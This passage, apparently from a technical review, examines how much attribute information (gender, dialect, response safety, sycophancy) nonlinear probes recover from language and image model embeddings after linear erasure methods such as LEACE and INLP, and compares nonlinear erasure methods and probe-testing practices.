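Avitan and colleagues report signs of curvature in the embeddings they used for sycophancy. Within small neighbourhoods, the embeddings varied along an estimated 34 to 53 dimensions, far fewer than their number of coordinates. The direction that best indicated sycophancy also differed considerably between neighbourhoods. Both observations fit a curved surface on which no single direction indicates sycophancy everywhere, although noise in estimating the local directions would also make them differ. These observations don't show how much of the information left after LEACE comes from the curvature.

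Encryption is the extreme case. The pair (*g*, *gz*) is a simple cipher, with *g* as the key and *gz* as the encrypted message, and neither coordinate alone contains any information about *z*. Someone who knows how the original embedding (*z*, *g*, *gz*) was constructed can erase *z* without losing any other information by keeping only *g*, because *gz* contains nothing beyond *z* and *g*. Without that knowledge, they would first have to discover the relation, which a good cipher makes infeasible.

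This reasoning led Belrose and colleagues to conjecture that erasing an attribute is at least as hard as extracting it. They conclude that it is generally intractable to protect an embedding against nonlinear probes without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They also note that earlier nonlinear edits designed against one family of functions worked poorly against others.

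Belrose and colleagues don't prove the conjecture, which is about the worst case. An encrypted attribute does little harm if nobody can decode it. The danger arises when the person editing the embedding lacks the key but whoever or whatever uses the embedding later has it. The later layers of a network could have the key, since they train together with the layers that produce the embedding. Belrose and colleagues give no example of a trained network that encrypts an attribute in this way. They leave open whether a network trained with linear erasure at every layer would learn to get around it by encoding the attribute in a completely nonlinear form.

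## How much do nonlinear probes recover from real embeddings after linear erasure?

A small neural network can recover gender from some text embeddings almost as well after linear erasure as before it. On biographies encoded by BERT, its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.6% after LEACE. Probes have scored much lower on other models and attributes, sometimes no better than the majority baseline, but many of those probes were trained on only a few thousand examples.

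### The 2020 result on GloVe

In the best-known measurement, a linear SVM distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 49.3% accuracy after INLP was applied to GloVe embeddings, about the same as guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a neural network with one hidden layer, whose units each compute a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero. The network reached 85.0% accuracy.

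An accuracy score also puts a lower limit on the mutual information between the embedding and the attribute. If an attribute has two values and a probe is wrong with probability *e*, Fano's inequality gives

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − *h*(*e*), where *h*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

At an error rate of 0.15, *h*(*e*) is 0.61, so the edited GloVe embeddings still carried at least 0.39 of the original 1 bit of information about a word's gender label.

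This result is now mainly of historical interest because most later benchmarks use LEACE and test it on activations from language and image models as well as on GloVe.

### Recovery after LEACE

In 2025, Saillenfest and Lemberger tested LEACE on three data sets to compare it with their own nonlinear method. Two were the GloVe words and the Bias in Bios biographies. The third was DIAL, a collection of about 176,000 tweets labelled as African-American English or Standard American English. This label serves as "race" in the data set, although it describes a style of writing. The tweet embeddings came from DeepMoji, a network fine-tuned to predict sentiment. The probe was a standard neural network from the scikit-learn library, and the scores are averages over five runs.

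Avitan and colleagues used activations from halfway through each of the 13 language models described earlier. Their probe had one hidden layer of 128 units. They trained it for at most 200 steps, ending early if its results on a validation set stopped improving.

| Attribute and embedding | Edit | Training examples | Majority baseline | Nonlinear accuracy before | Nonlinear accuracy after | Source |
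|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of words (two labels), GloVe | INLP | 11,000 | 50.0% | 100% (linear probe) | 85.0% | Ravfogel and colleagues |
| Gender of words (two labels), GloVe | LEACE | 10,800 | 50.0% | 100% | 96.3% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Gender of words (three labels), GloVe | LEACE | 10,800 | 33.3% | 100% | 81.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Gender in biographies, BERT | LEACE | 260,000 | 53.5% | 99.4% | 98.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
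| Dialect of tweets, DeepMoji | LEACE | 160,000 | 50.0% | 88.0% | 84.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Gender in biographies, 13 language models | LEACE | 7,200 | 53.9% | – | 74.3% | Avitan and colleagues |
| Safety of a response, 13 language models | LEACE | 7,200 | 51.0% | – | 73.2% | Avitan and colleagues |
| Sycophancy, 13 language models | LEACE | 7,200 | 56.0% | – | 69.3% | Avitan and colleagues |

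The number of training examples is the approximate size of the training split, and the last three rows are averages over the models. Those rows have no "before" score because the paper shows the original accuracies only in charts.

In the BERT row, LEACE removed less than 2% of the probe's advantage over the baseline. By Fano's inequality, at least 0.89 of a possible 0.997 bits of information about gender remained. For dialect, LEACE removed about 9% of the advantage. Probe accuracy on other tasks barely changed, falling from 80.0% to 79.8% for predicting profession from the BERT embeddings and from 75.8% to 75.7% for predicting sentiment from the tweets.

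Sampling error in the edit can't explain these scores. If the classes were normally distributed, the formula given earlier for that error predicts that a linear probe using the exact leftover direction would be right about 52% of the time on the biographies, with about 260,000 training examples and 768 dimensions, and about 58% of the time on the two-label GloVe words. The rest of the 98.6% and 96.3% accuracy has to come from nonlinear patterns.

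The same is true of the language models, where the leftover mean difference could be much larger because there were only 7,200 examples and up to 5,376 dimensions. Avitan and colleagues trained the probe on the same examples they had used to fit LEACE, so after erasure those examples contained no linear pattern for the probe to learn.

On the three-label version of the GloVe data, accuracy fell much further, to 81.1%. The probe still separated male-biased from female-biased words 96.3% of the time, so most of the new mistakes probably involved neutral words.

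### Differences between edits

The network recovered less gender information from GloVe after INLP (85.0%) than after LEACE (96.3%). The two experiments trained their probes differently, but it makes sense that INLP would leave less to recover, because deleting more directions can accidentally remove more nonlinear information. INLP deleted at least one direction in each of its 35 rounds, while LEACE deleted two of the 300 dimensions.

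Avitan and colleagues used the same nonlinear probe to compare LEACE and INLP. Averaged over the 39 combinations of model and attribute, the probe's accuracy was 18.6 points above the baseline after LEACE and about 14 points above after INLP. The comparison slightly favours INLP, because they reported the INLP round that left the probe's accuracy closest to the baseline (within a limit on damage to other information), whereas LEACE produces only one result.

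Nearly all of INLP's advantage came from sycophancy. On Mistral-7B, the probe for sycophancy was 37 points above the baseline after LEACE and 0.3 points above it after INLP. On the two Llama models, it was 30 and 34.5 points above the baseline after LEACE and 0.3 after INLP. INLP deleted many more directions than LEACE, but this hardly helped for gender on Mistral-7B, where the probe was 31.2 points above the baseline after LEACE and 29.5 after INLP.

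These results fit the earlier finding that deleting two directions after LEACE removes nearly all the remaining information about sycophancy. If the nonlinear pattern lies in a few directions, INLP may well delete those too. The paper describes sycophancy as already solved by linear methods. That is true of INLP on these three models and of LEACE followed by the two extra deletions, but not of LEACE alone.

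### Differences between models and attributes

The averages in the table hide large differences between models. These are the nonlinear probes' accuracies after LEACE for eight of the 13 models. The baseline is 53.9% for gender and 51.0% for safety, and it varies between models for sycophancy.

| Model | Gender | Safety | Sycophancy (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 70.9% | 75.2% | 55.0% (55.0%) |
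| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.7% | 71.8% | 67.5% (67.5%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 72.2% | 71.5% | 64.3% (54.3%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63.8% | 62.3% | 75.1% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-1B | 70.8% | 72.6% | 72.7% (55.1%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.9% | 58.9% | 61.3% (55.6%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.9% | 83.7% | 89.6% (55.1%) |
| Mistral-7B | 85.1% | 82.5% | 92.0% (55.1%) |

No attribute leaves a similar amount of information for nonlinear probes to recover in every model. For sycophancy, the probes recover nothing from the Qwen models but reach 92% accuracy on Mistral-7B. The model family seems to matter more than the attribute, since the probes recover a lot about all three attributes from Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Model size has no consistent effect, as the score for gender rises with size among the Qwen models but falls between the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

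The image results vary just as much. Avitan and colleagues erased 40 facial attributes, one at a time, from the image model CLIP's embeddings of CelebA photographs. The accuracy of nonlinear probes averaged 6.4 points above the baseline after LEACE and 5.5 points above it after INLP. For "attractive", it was 15.3 points above the baseline after LEACE and 17.7 after INLP. For "arched eyebrows", it was 9.7 and 6.7 points above, respectively, and for "bags under eyes", it was within half a point of the baseline after either method.

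We don't know how the information left after linear erasure changes from layer to layer. The language-model activations all came from the middle of the network, and the BERT vectors came from the last layer. The experiments also used different models, probes and amounts of data, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of the layer.

### Probe size and training data

Both papers probed biography embeddings for gender after LEACE, but one reports 98.6% for BERT and the other an average of 74.3% for the middle layers of other models. BERT may encode gender more strongly than those layers do, but its probe also trained on about 36 times as many examples.

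Nonlinear probes need more data than linear ones because they have more weights to learn. For an embedding of 768 numbers, a linear probe learns 768 weights and a constant. A general quadratic probe learns another 295,296 weights, one for each square and each product of two different coordinates. A neural network doesn't have to learn all of these separately, but with 7,200 examples it could easily miss a pattern that it would find with 260,000.

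Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured how hard the attribute was to learn, using the minimum description length. This is roughly the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who has the embeddings and uses a probe to predict the labels. It is small when a probe learns the attribute easily. For 100,000 of the biographies, it was 2,700 bits before the edit and 15,700 after LEACE. A different edit, which lowered the probe's accuracy to 54.1%, raised the description length to 193,500 bits. So LEACE made gender harder to learn, even though the probe's final accuracy hardly changed. A probe with less data would probably have lost more accuracy.

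The dialect labels were hard to learn even before any edit, with a description length of 136,200 bits. It was 190,000 bits after LEACE and more than 300,000 after the most thorough edits.

There is less direct evidence about how the probe's size affects the results. Simai and colleagues argue that a weak probe makes erasure look more successful than it is, and note that much of the earlier work used scikit-learn's network with a single hidden layer of 100 units. Their own probe has five hidden layers of 128 units each, and they train it three times from different starting weights and keep the highest accuracy. They tested INLP and other methods this way on Bias in Bios. On BERT embeddings, every method except their own and that of Akbari and colleagues either retained considerably more gender information or lost substantially more profession information.

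A larger probe could not raise accuracy much for gender in BERT, where the small probe is already right 98.6% of the time. It might raise accuracy more for the attributes and models with middling scores, but testing this would require an experiment that varies only the probe's size.

### Cases where the probe found little

In 5 of the 39 combinations of language model and attribute, nonlinear probes were no more accurate than the majority baseline after LEACE. Four of these were for sycophancy (in the three Qwen models and Gemma-3-4B), and the fifth was for gender in Gemma-3-12B. After INLP, this happened in 7 or 8 combinations, depending on how much damage to other information the researchers allowed. For the 40 facial attributes, the probes' accuracy was within half a point of the baseline on 16 attributes after LEACE and on 26 after INLP.

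Some of these results probably reflect the probe's limits more than the embeddings' content. In all five LEACE cases, accuracy equals the baseline to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, which is what happens when a probe gives every example the same answer. For gender in Gemma-3-12B, accuracy rose from 53.9% to 60.6% when Avitan and colleagues deleted two more directions after LEACE. Chance variation with 2,400 test examples is only about one point. Deleting directions can't add information about gender, so the embeddings must already have contained some that the first probe missed.

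The image results are also weak evidence of successful erasure. Each attribute had 1,200 training photographs and 300 test photographs, so a half-point difference in percentage accuracy is only one or two test photographs. Accuracy is insensitive for rare attributes such as baldness, where always guessing "not bald" is nearly always right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* used far more CelebA photographs and measured AUROC, and it found the large and mostly nonlinear remainders within subgroups described earlier.

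An older study seems to contradict the high recovery scores for gender. In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, Vargas and Cotterell (2020) tested whether gender lies in a linear subspace of word embeddings (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent), as Bolukbasi and colleagues had assumed. They built a nonlinear version of the method that uses kernels to search for a curved structure instead. They concluded that a linear subspace captures gender bias well, so the nonlinear method adds little.

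But information can lie in a linear subspace without being linearly readable, as in the earlier example of the edited embedding (0, *g*, *gz*). Vargas and Cotterell's conclusion about where gender bias is located is compatible with the recovery scores, which measure what a probe can still recover after an edit has deleted only one or two dimensions.

Saillenfest and Lemberger start from the same linear subspace hypothesis. Their method deletes a subspace chosen to remove nonlinear information too. To bring accuracy close to chance, it has to delete many more dimensions than LEACE does.

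### Which attributes have been measured

The evidence is strongest for binary gender, where most of the information survives LEACE in two kinds of embedding with very different labels. The dialect evidence comes from one encoder, and the sycophancy and safety evidence comes from one layer per model and one small probe. These scores show that nonlinear probes can still recover a lot of information after linear erasure in several language models, but the scores are too uncertain to rank the models or to show that an attribute is gone.

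For many other attributes, the published comparisons rely on linear probes. These include the results described earlier for part of speech and grammatical dependency in BERT, for the correctness of language models' answers, and for whether a hand is touching an object in V-JEPA2. If nonlinear information remained after erasure, it would most affect how we interpret the grammatical results, because researchers use erasure there to decide whether BERT depends on an attribute.

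A recent benchmark covers some new attributes, but its main comparison also relies on linear probes. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) includes the background of bird photographs (land or water) and whether an online comment mentions gender or sexual orientation. Before any edit, a linear probe's balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for the two classes, was about 90% for the background and 71% for the comments. The paper compares how well different methods preserve other information once this balanced accuracy has fallen below 55%, and treats nonlinear probes as an additional check. An edit can therefore meet the threshold even if nonlinear probes still recover much of the information about the attribute, as they do for gender in BERT after LEACE.

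All the attributes in the table above have two or three classes. Results may differ for attributes with many classes, such as profession, and for continuous ones, such as age.

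## What does a nonlinear probe's success or failure show?

If a probe beats the majority baseline on new data by more than chance would explain, the embedding and the attribute are statistically dependent. But the probe may be using some other property that correlates with the attribute. A probe's failure is weaker evidence, because a different probe might succeed on the same embeddings.

### Correlated properties

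Suppose an embedding encodes only a person's profession. Half the people are nurses, 80% of them women, and half are surgeons, 80% of them men. A probe can predict gender with 80% accuracy by labeling every nurse a woman and every surgeon a man. This is a privacy leak, since anyone with the embedding can make the same guess, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model represents gender separately from profession.

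In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trained a language model, RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. They used only examples without negation words such as "never", so the model had no reason to use negation. They then trained probes to detect negation from the model's embeddings. The probes' accuracy was about 50% when negation and contradiction were unrelated in the probes' data, and it rose as the researchers made the two more strongly correlated.

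Profession alone can't explain the highest scores for gender in biographies. A probe that used only profession could do no better than guess the more common gender in each profession. It could reach the 98.6% accuracy found for BERT after LEACE only if nearly every profession were almost entirely male or almost entirely female. The average of 74.3% for the 13 language models is harder to interpret, because profession might account for part of it.

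One check is to score the probe on people who break the correlation, such as male nurses and female surgeons. Kumar and colleagues compare this accuracy with that of a "clean" probe, trained on people from only one profession so it can't learn to use profession. If the ordinary probe is right 60% of the time on these people and the clean probe 80%, the ordinary probe's "spuriousness score" is |1 − 0.6/0.8| = 0.25. A score of zero means the two probes do equally well.

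### Removing an attribute with a probe

One might expect a probe to ignore profession if the embedding also encodes gender perfectly. Kumar and colleagues prove that a linear SVM may use profession anyway. In this example, the first coordinate encodes gender and the second encodes profession:

| Person | Original embedding | After projecting out the SVM's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
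| Female surgeon | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The first coordinate alone separates women from men, with the nearest points at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The direction (1, 1)/√2 increases that distance to 1.41, so the SVM selects it and gives profession as much weight as gender. Projecting out this direction gives the female nurse and the male surgeon identical embeddings, which removes the information about their professions. The embeddings of the other two people, who also differ in both gender and profession, remain distinct.

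The proof requires that profession separates the genders among the points nearest the boundary. Here, those points are the female nurse and the male surgeon. Kumar and colleagues also prove that later rounds of INLP can't undo the damage from the first.

They tested this on classifiers they had trained not to use the attribute, so removing it should have made no difference. When the attribute was correlated with the task, INLP eventually reduced the contradiction classifier to random guessing. Two tweet classifiers fell below 60% accuracy. Under amnesic probing, these drops would count as evidence that the classifiers used the attribute.

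Adversarial training, which trains an embedding to make a probe fail, has a similar problem. In the contradiction task, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the level that the correlation alone would give. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can be equally accurate on an embedding that contains the attribute's own features and on one that doesn't, so its accuracy doesn't show whether those features are present.

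The proofs concern linear probes and assume a fixed embedding in which the attribute and the task occupy separate coordinates. The INLP probes for real text were also weak, since each was trained in a single pass through at most 8,000 examples. LEACE doesn't train a probe, so the result about SVMs doesn't apply to it. But it equalises the average embeddings of men and women, which also removes any average difference that comes from their professions.

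### Control tasks

A flexible probe might also succeed by memorising its training examples. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in a vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. No grammatical rule predicts these tags, so a probe has to learn them word by word. The difference between its accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones is its selectivity. These are results for embeddings from ELMo, an early language model:

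| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gains 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real tags, but more than 21 points on the random ones. Its slightly higher score on the real tags may therefore reflect its capacity more than information in the embeddings.

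Memorising training examples helps a probe on test data only if the same inputs recur. In the GloVe experiments, each word has one vector and the test words don't appear in the training data, so memorising can't explain the 96.3% accuracy after LEACE. Memorising is a bigger concern when probing for part of speech, because common words appear in both training and test sentences.

Selectivity is also an imperfect measure, because a probe's accuracy on the random tags partly reflects the embeddings. The tags depend on which word the input is, and embeddings contain that information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection after its method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags. The method looked like the worst of the probes compared when judged by selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

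Comparison with random labels also can't show whether a probe relies on a correlated property. A gender probe that used only profession would still do much better on real labels than on random ones, so it would have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the embedding encodes the property.

A different control, which shuffles labels only within groups, addresses this problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position.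 The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control probes' by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. Shuffling gender labels within each profession would work the same way, because the control probe could then learn only what profession reveals about gender.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed scoring probes by description length, the measure that Saillenfest and Lemberger used for gender in biographies. In the "online" version, the sender of the labels and the receiver, who has only the embeddings, proceed as follows:

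1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without using the embeddings.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label costs −log₂ *q* bits, where *q* is the probability the probe gave it.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until no labels are left.

The description length is short if the probe predicts well after seeing few examples. For one layer of ELMo, a neural network's accuracy was 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the description lengths differed far more, at 96,000 and 515,000 bits.

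A short description also gives a lower bound on the mutual information, since on average using the embeddings can't save more bits than they contain about the labels. For gender in the BERT biographies after LEACE, this bound is 0.84 bits per biography, close to the 0.89 bits from Fano's inequality.

A long description proves much less than a short one. After the more thorough edit mentioned earlier, describing the labels with the probe took 193,500 bits, nearly twice as many as without the embeddings. The probe must often have been confidently wrong, but a better probe might still have found information about the attribute.

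### When probes fail

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show how misleading a failed linear probe can be. They trained 30 small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Each network compressed inputs of 16 numbers, each zero 90% of the time, into a hidden vector of four numbers.

The attribute was whether one number, B, was present. The researchers first trained the output layer to stop outputting B, then trained the whole network to reconstruct the other 15 numbers. B is unrelated to those numbers, so its effect on the hidden vector only interfered with the task, and training shrank that effect to about 1% of its original size.

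One study tested the hidden vectors with linear probes and with boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the coordinates. It repeated the tree test after adding random noise equal to 10% of the typical size of the original activations.

| Probe | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.867 | 0.508 |
| Boosted trees | 0.931 | 0.718 |
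| Boosted trees, with noise | 0.915 | 0.506 |

The trees detected B, although the linear result alone would suggest that the network had deleted it. Much of their success probably comes from nearly empty inputs. In about 21% of inputs, the other 15 numbers are all zero, so the hidden vector is exactly zero when B is absent and very slightly different when B is present. A little noise hides this difference. Detecting B in those cases alone would give an AUROC of about 0.69.

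Whether such a fragile signal counts as present depends on the purpose. It counts as present if the standard is statistical independence, because shrinking a signal doesn't reduce its mutual information with the attribute if the recipient can magnify it again. A company that shares exact embeddings should therefore worry about it. Adding noise before sharing them would help, and in this example it would do little harm to strong signals, since the trees' AUROC for the original, strong signal fell only from 0.931 to 0.915.

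The signal is weaker evidence that a network uses the attribute, because a later layer would need large weights to magnify it, and training often discourages them. Samanta and colleagues point out that their noise is a stress test, not a model of the noise in real networks, and that they haven't tested real models.

### Edits that make an attribute easier to find

By the data processing inequality, an edit that depends only on the embedding, such as INLP or LEACE, can't add information about the attribute. It can still make existing information easier to extract, as decryption does. With unlimited data and perfect training, however, a linear edit can't improve a neural probe's best score. The first layer of a neural network already multiplies its input by a matrix, so anything a network can compute from *Ax* + *c*, a network of the same size can compute from *x*. With limited data, a linear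 edit sometimes does improve the probe's score, as it does for gender in Gemma-3-12B.

An edit that uses the true label can add information. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a post by the research group behind LEACE, gives the formula for a binary attribute as

*x′* = *x* − (*z* − *p*) *d*

where *z* is 1 or 0, *p* is the share of examples with *z* = 1, and *d* is the mean difference. Suppose that *x* is 1 with probability 0.3 in the red class and 0.7 in the blue class, and is otherwise 0. If the classes are equally common, the edit adds 0.2 to every red value and subtracts 0.2 from every blue one:

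| Class | *x* | Probability within the class | *x′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Red | 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Both classes now have a mean of 0.5, so the embedding is linearly guarded. But each of the four values occurs in only one class, so the edited number completely determines the class. The edit raised the accuracy of the best guess from 70% to 100% and the mutual information from 0.12 bits to 1 bit. Ordinary LEACE would replace every value with 0.5, which would remove all the information in the embedding, including information about the class.

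Real embeddings rarely take so few values, but the effect can still appear. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that networks trained from scratch on embeddings edited this way often predicted the attribute better than networks trained on the originals. The chest X-ray study described earlier found a similar effect within diagnosis groups. EleutherAI therefore recommends the edit mainly for models that are no longer being trained, because they can't learn to use the traces it leaves.

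The label can also enter an edit indirectly. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) edited single scores, such as a reward model's rating of an answer, to remove the influence of surface features like length and word overlap. They used linear regression to predict each score from those features, then subtracted the prediction. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, they tested how well a nonlinear probe could recover a yes-or-no decision that depended only on the surface features. The probe's score rose from 0.581 before the edit to 0.827 after it.

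Weon and Kang suggest that the edit moved the information into a nonlinear pattern, but the edit may also have added information. The edited score is *s* − *g*(*φ*), where *s* is the original score and *g*(*φ*) is the prediction from the surface features *φ*. Because *φ* is computed from the text rather than from *s*, the edited score isn't a function of *s* alone, and the data processing inequality doesn't apply. The features *φ* also determine the decision that the probe is used to recover, so the edit can introduce information about the attribute it is meant to remove.

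The rise isn't inevitable. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) used a similar subtraction and found only a small nonlinear remainder in single scores. But after LEACE, it found a large remainder in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, where a neural network had an AUROC of 0.96 and a linear probe had 0.47.

### How to test an edit

A sound test of an edit has these steps:

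1. Use separate examples to fit the edit, train the probes and compute the scores. Keep related examples, such as several answers to one question, in the same set. If data are scarce, rotate the sets so that no example helps to fit the edit or probe that later scores it.
2. Score the probes on the original embeddings first. If a probe barely beats the baseline before the edit, its failure afterwards says little about the edit.
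3. Apply the edit to the test examples without using their labels, unless it will have those labels in real use.
4. Train new probes on the edited embeddings. An old probe can fail simply because the edit moved the points.
5. Try several families of probe, such as linear classifiers, neural networks of different sizes and boosted trees. Include some that the edit wasn't designed to defeat. Simai and colleagues also use tests of statistical dependence on held-out data alongside their nonlinear probes.
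6. Repeat the test with different amounts of training data. If the scores are still rising at the largest amount, the probes haven't yet found everything they could.
7. If the attribute correlates with another property, such as profession, train and score probes within each group as well.

Each probe's score is only a lower limit on what a better probe could recover, so the best probe's score matters more than the average. Researchers should choose the best probe using validation data, because picking the highest of many test scores would overstate how much information remains.

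## Can the nonlinear remainder be removed too, and at what cost?

Newer methods can remove most of the nonlinear remainder from some embeddings. On BERT's embeddings of the biographies, an autoencoder from 2026 reduced the accuracy of nonlinear gender probes to within about three points of the majority baseline, but accuracy at predicting profession also fell by about six points. No method guarantees erasure for the embeddings it actually produces, and when the attribute is correlated with information worth keeping, removing it unavoidably loses some of that information.

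### Linear erasure in a richer space

A nonlinear pattern can become linear if we add coordinates. In the earlier example, the edited embedding was (0, *g*, *gz*), and *z* could not be predicted from any weighted sum of its coordinates. If we call the last two coordinates *a* and *b* and add their product, we get (*a*, *b*, *ab*) = (*g*, *gz*, *z*). The last coordinate is now *z* itself, and a linear edit can delete it.

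A kernel is a formula that takes two embeddings and computes the dot product of their extended lists without writing those lists out. For embeddings of two numbers, a polynomial kernel of degree 2 corresponds to a list of six numbers, and a Gaussian kernel corresponds to an infinite list. In 2022, Ravfogel and colleagues used kernels to run the R-LACE game in the extended space, between a linear predictor and a projection that deletes one direction. They approximated each extended list with 1,024 numbers to keep the computation manageable.

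The projected point must then be converted back into an ordinary embedding, but no embedding may correspond to it exactly. In the example, the projection produces (*g*, *gz*, 0), but the third entry should be the product of the first two, which isn't zero. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to output the embedding whose extended list is closest to the projected point. With only these three features, the best match under their training objective shrinks both coordinates to about 59% of their size. The product of the coordinates still has the same sign as *z*, so the attribute is fully recoverable.

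The conversion worked better on GloVe, at least against the kernel used for the edit. Before the edit, every kernel tested predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. When the same kernel and settings were used for the edit and the prediction, accuracy fell to an average of 59% for a polynomial kernel, 69% for a Gaussian kernel and 75% for a Laplace kernel, where guessing gives about 50%. But a polynomial kernel with different settings still reached 98% after the polynomial edit, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel was used for the edit. Combining several kernels didn't help.

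The protection fails to transfer because a different kernel, or the same kernel with different settings, uses different features. For example, a degree-2 kernel has no feature for the product of three coordinates, so it would miss the attribute in (*g*, *h*, *ghz*). The edit lowered accuracy at predicting profession from BERT's vectors only slightly, from 76.9% to 74.2%, but it left most of the information about gender in place.

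### Moving embeddings to a probe's boundary

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, replaced the kernel with a neural probe. The probe gives each embedding a score *f*(*x*), which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Their method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), moves each embedding towards the boundary where the score is zero:

*x′* = *x* − *f*(*x*) ∇*f*(*x*) / ‖∇*f*(*x*)‖²

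Here ∇*f*(*x*) is the gradient, which points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. If the probe is linear, the formula is an orthogonal projection and the method is the same as INLP.

In the earlier example with different spread, both classes had a mean of zero, and the best rule was to guess blue when *x* was more than 1.36 from zero. A nonlinear probe, such as a small network, can compute the score |*x*| − 1.36. If *x* is 3, the score is 1.64, and the edit moves *x* to 1.36, where the score is zero. It moves every positive number to 1.36 and every negative number to −1.36. Only the sign is left, and it is equally likely to be positive in both classes, so the edit removes the attribute, along with everything else that the size of *x* encoded.

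One step isn't enough for real embeddings. The formula treats the boundary as flat near each embedding, so the edited embedding may not land on it. A new probe may also find a different boundary. IGBP therefore trains a new probe on the edited embeddings and repeats the process.

After IGBP, an SVM with a radial kernel recovered gender from GloVe embeddings with 69.9% accuracy, compared with 94.4% after INLP and 96.2% after kernel erasure. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, a neural network's accuracy for gender fell from 99.3% to 69.7%, while accuracy for profession fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%. On the tweets, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 56.5% for dialect and from 73.9% to 72.9% for sentiment.

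IGBP thus does little damage, but 69.7% is still well above the baseline for gender. Iskander and colleagues note that the edit depends on the quality of its probes, so it may work poorly when there are few labelled examples. It also has to pass each new embedding through the whole sequence of probes. Avitan and colleagues found that IGBP left their probe more than 9 points above the baseline on average across the 39 combinations of language model and attribute described earlier.

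Avitan and colleagues suspected that the gradient damages other information when it moves embeddings to places where natural inputs never produce them. Their method, MANCE, limits the movement as follows:

1. Train a neural probe and compute the gradient of its score at each embedding.
2. Find the nearest neighbours of that embedding among the original, unedited embeddings, and the directions in which these neighbours vary most.
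3. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions, giving more weight to the directions with more variation.
4. Reduce the embedding's component along the result, moving it by at most a tenth of its average distance from its neighbours.
5. Repeat for 60 rounds, retraining the probe every eight rounds.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first removes the patterns that don't require a neural probe. It applies LEACE and then covariance matching, the step described earlier that deletes two more directions. Covariance matching finds these directions by subtracting one class's covariance matrix from the other's. For example, if three uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 4, 1 and 1 in one class and 1, 1 and 2 in the other, the differences are 3, 0 and −1. Covariance matching deletes the first and third coordinates because their differences are largest in absolute value.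 In general, any smaller differences along other directions remain.

Covariance matching was nearly enough for sycophancy, but removing gender information also required the later rounds. When Avitan and colleagues allowed profession accuracy to fall by up to 5 points, MANCE++ brought the gender probe to within half a point of the baseline on 12 of the 13 language models. When they allowed a fall of only 1 point, it did so on 3. A version that followed the full gradient and didn't use the neighbours left the probe an average of 6 to 10 points above the baseline in the combinations where it met the limit.

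These results probably overstate how much information was erased. For each model and attribute, the researchers reported the round whose test score came closest to the baseline, so they used the test data both to choose the result and to measure it. They also used the small probe that had failed to detect information about gender in Gemma-3-12B after LEACE. A larger probe, or one from a different family, might detect more of the remaining information.

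### Making whole distributions match

Other methods compare whole classes instead of following one probe. FaRM (2022) and KRaM (2023) are based on rate-distortion theory, which gives the number of bits needed to describe a set of vectors to a fixed precision. More spread-out vectors need more bits. According to Saillenfest and Lemberger, both methods train a neural network to scatter the embeddings within each class. If every class fills the available space, the classes overlap and a probe can't separate them.

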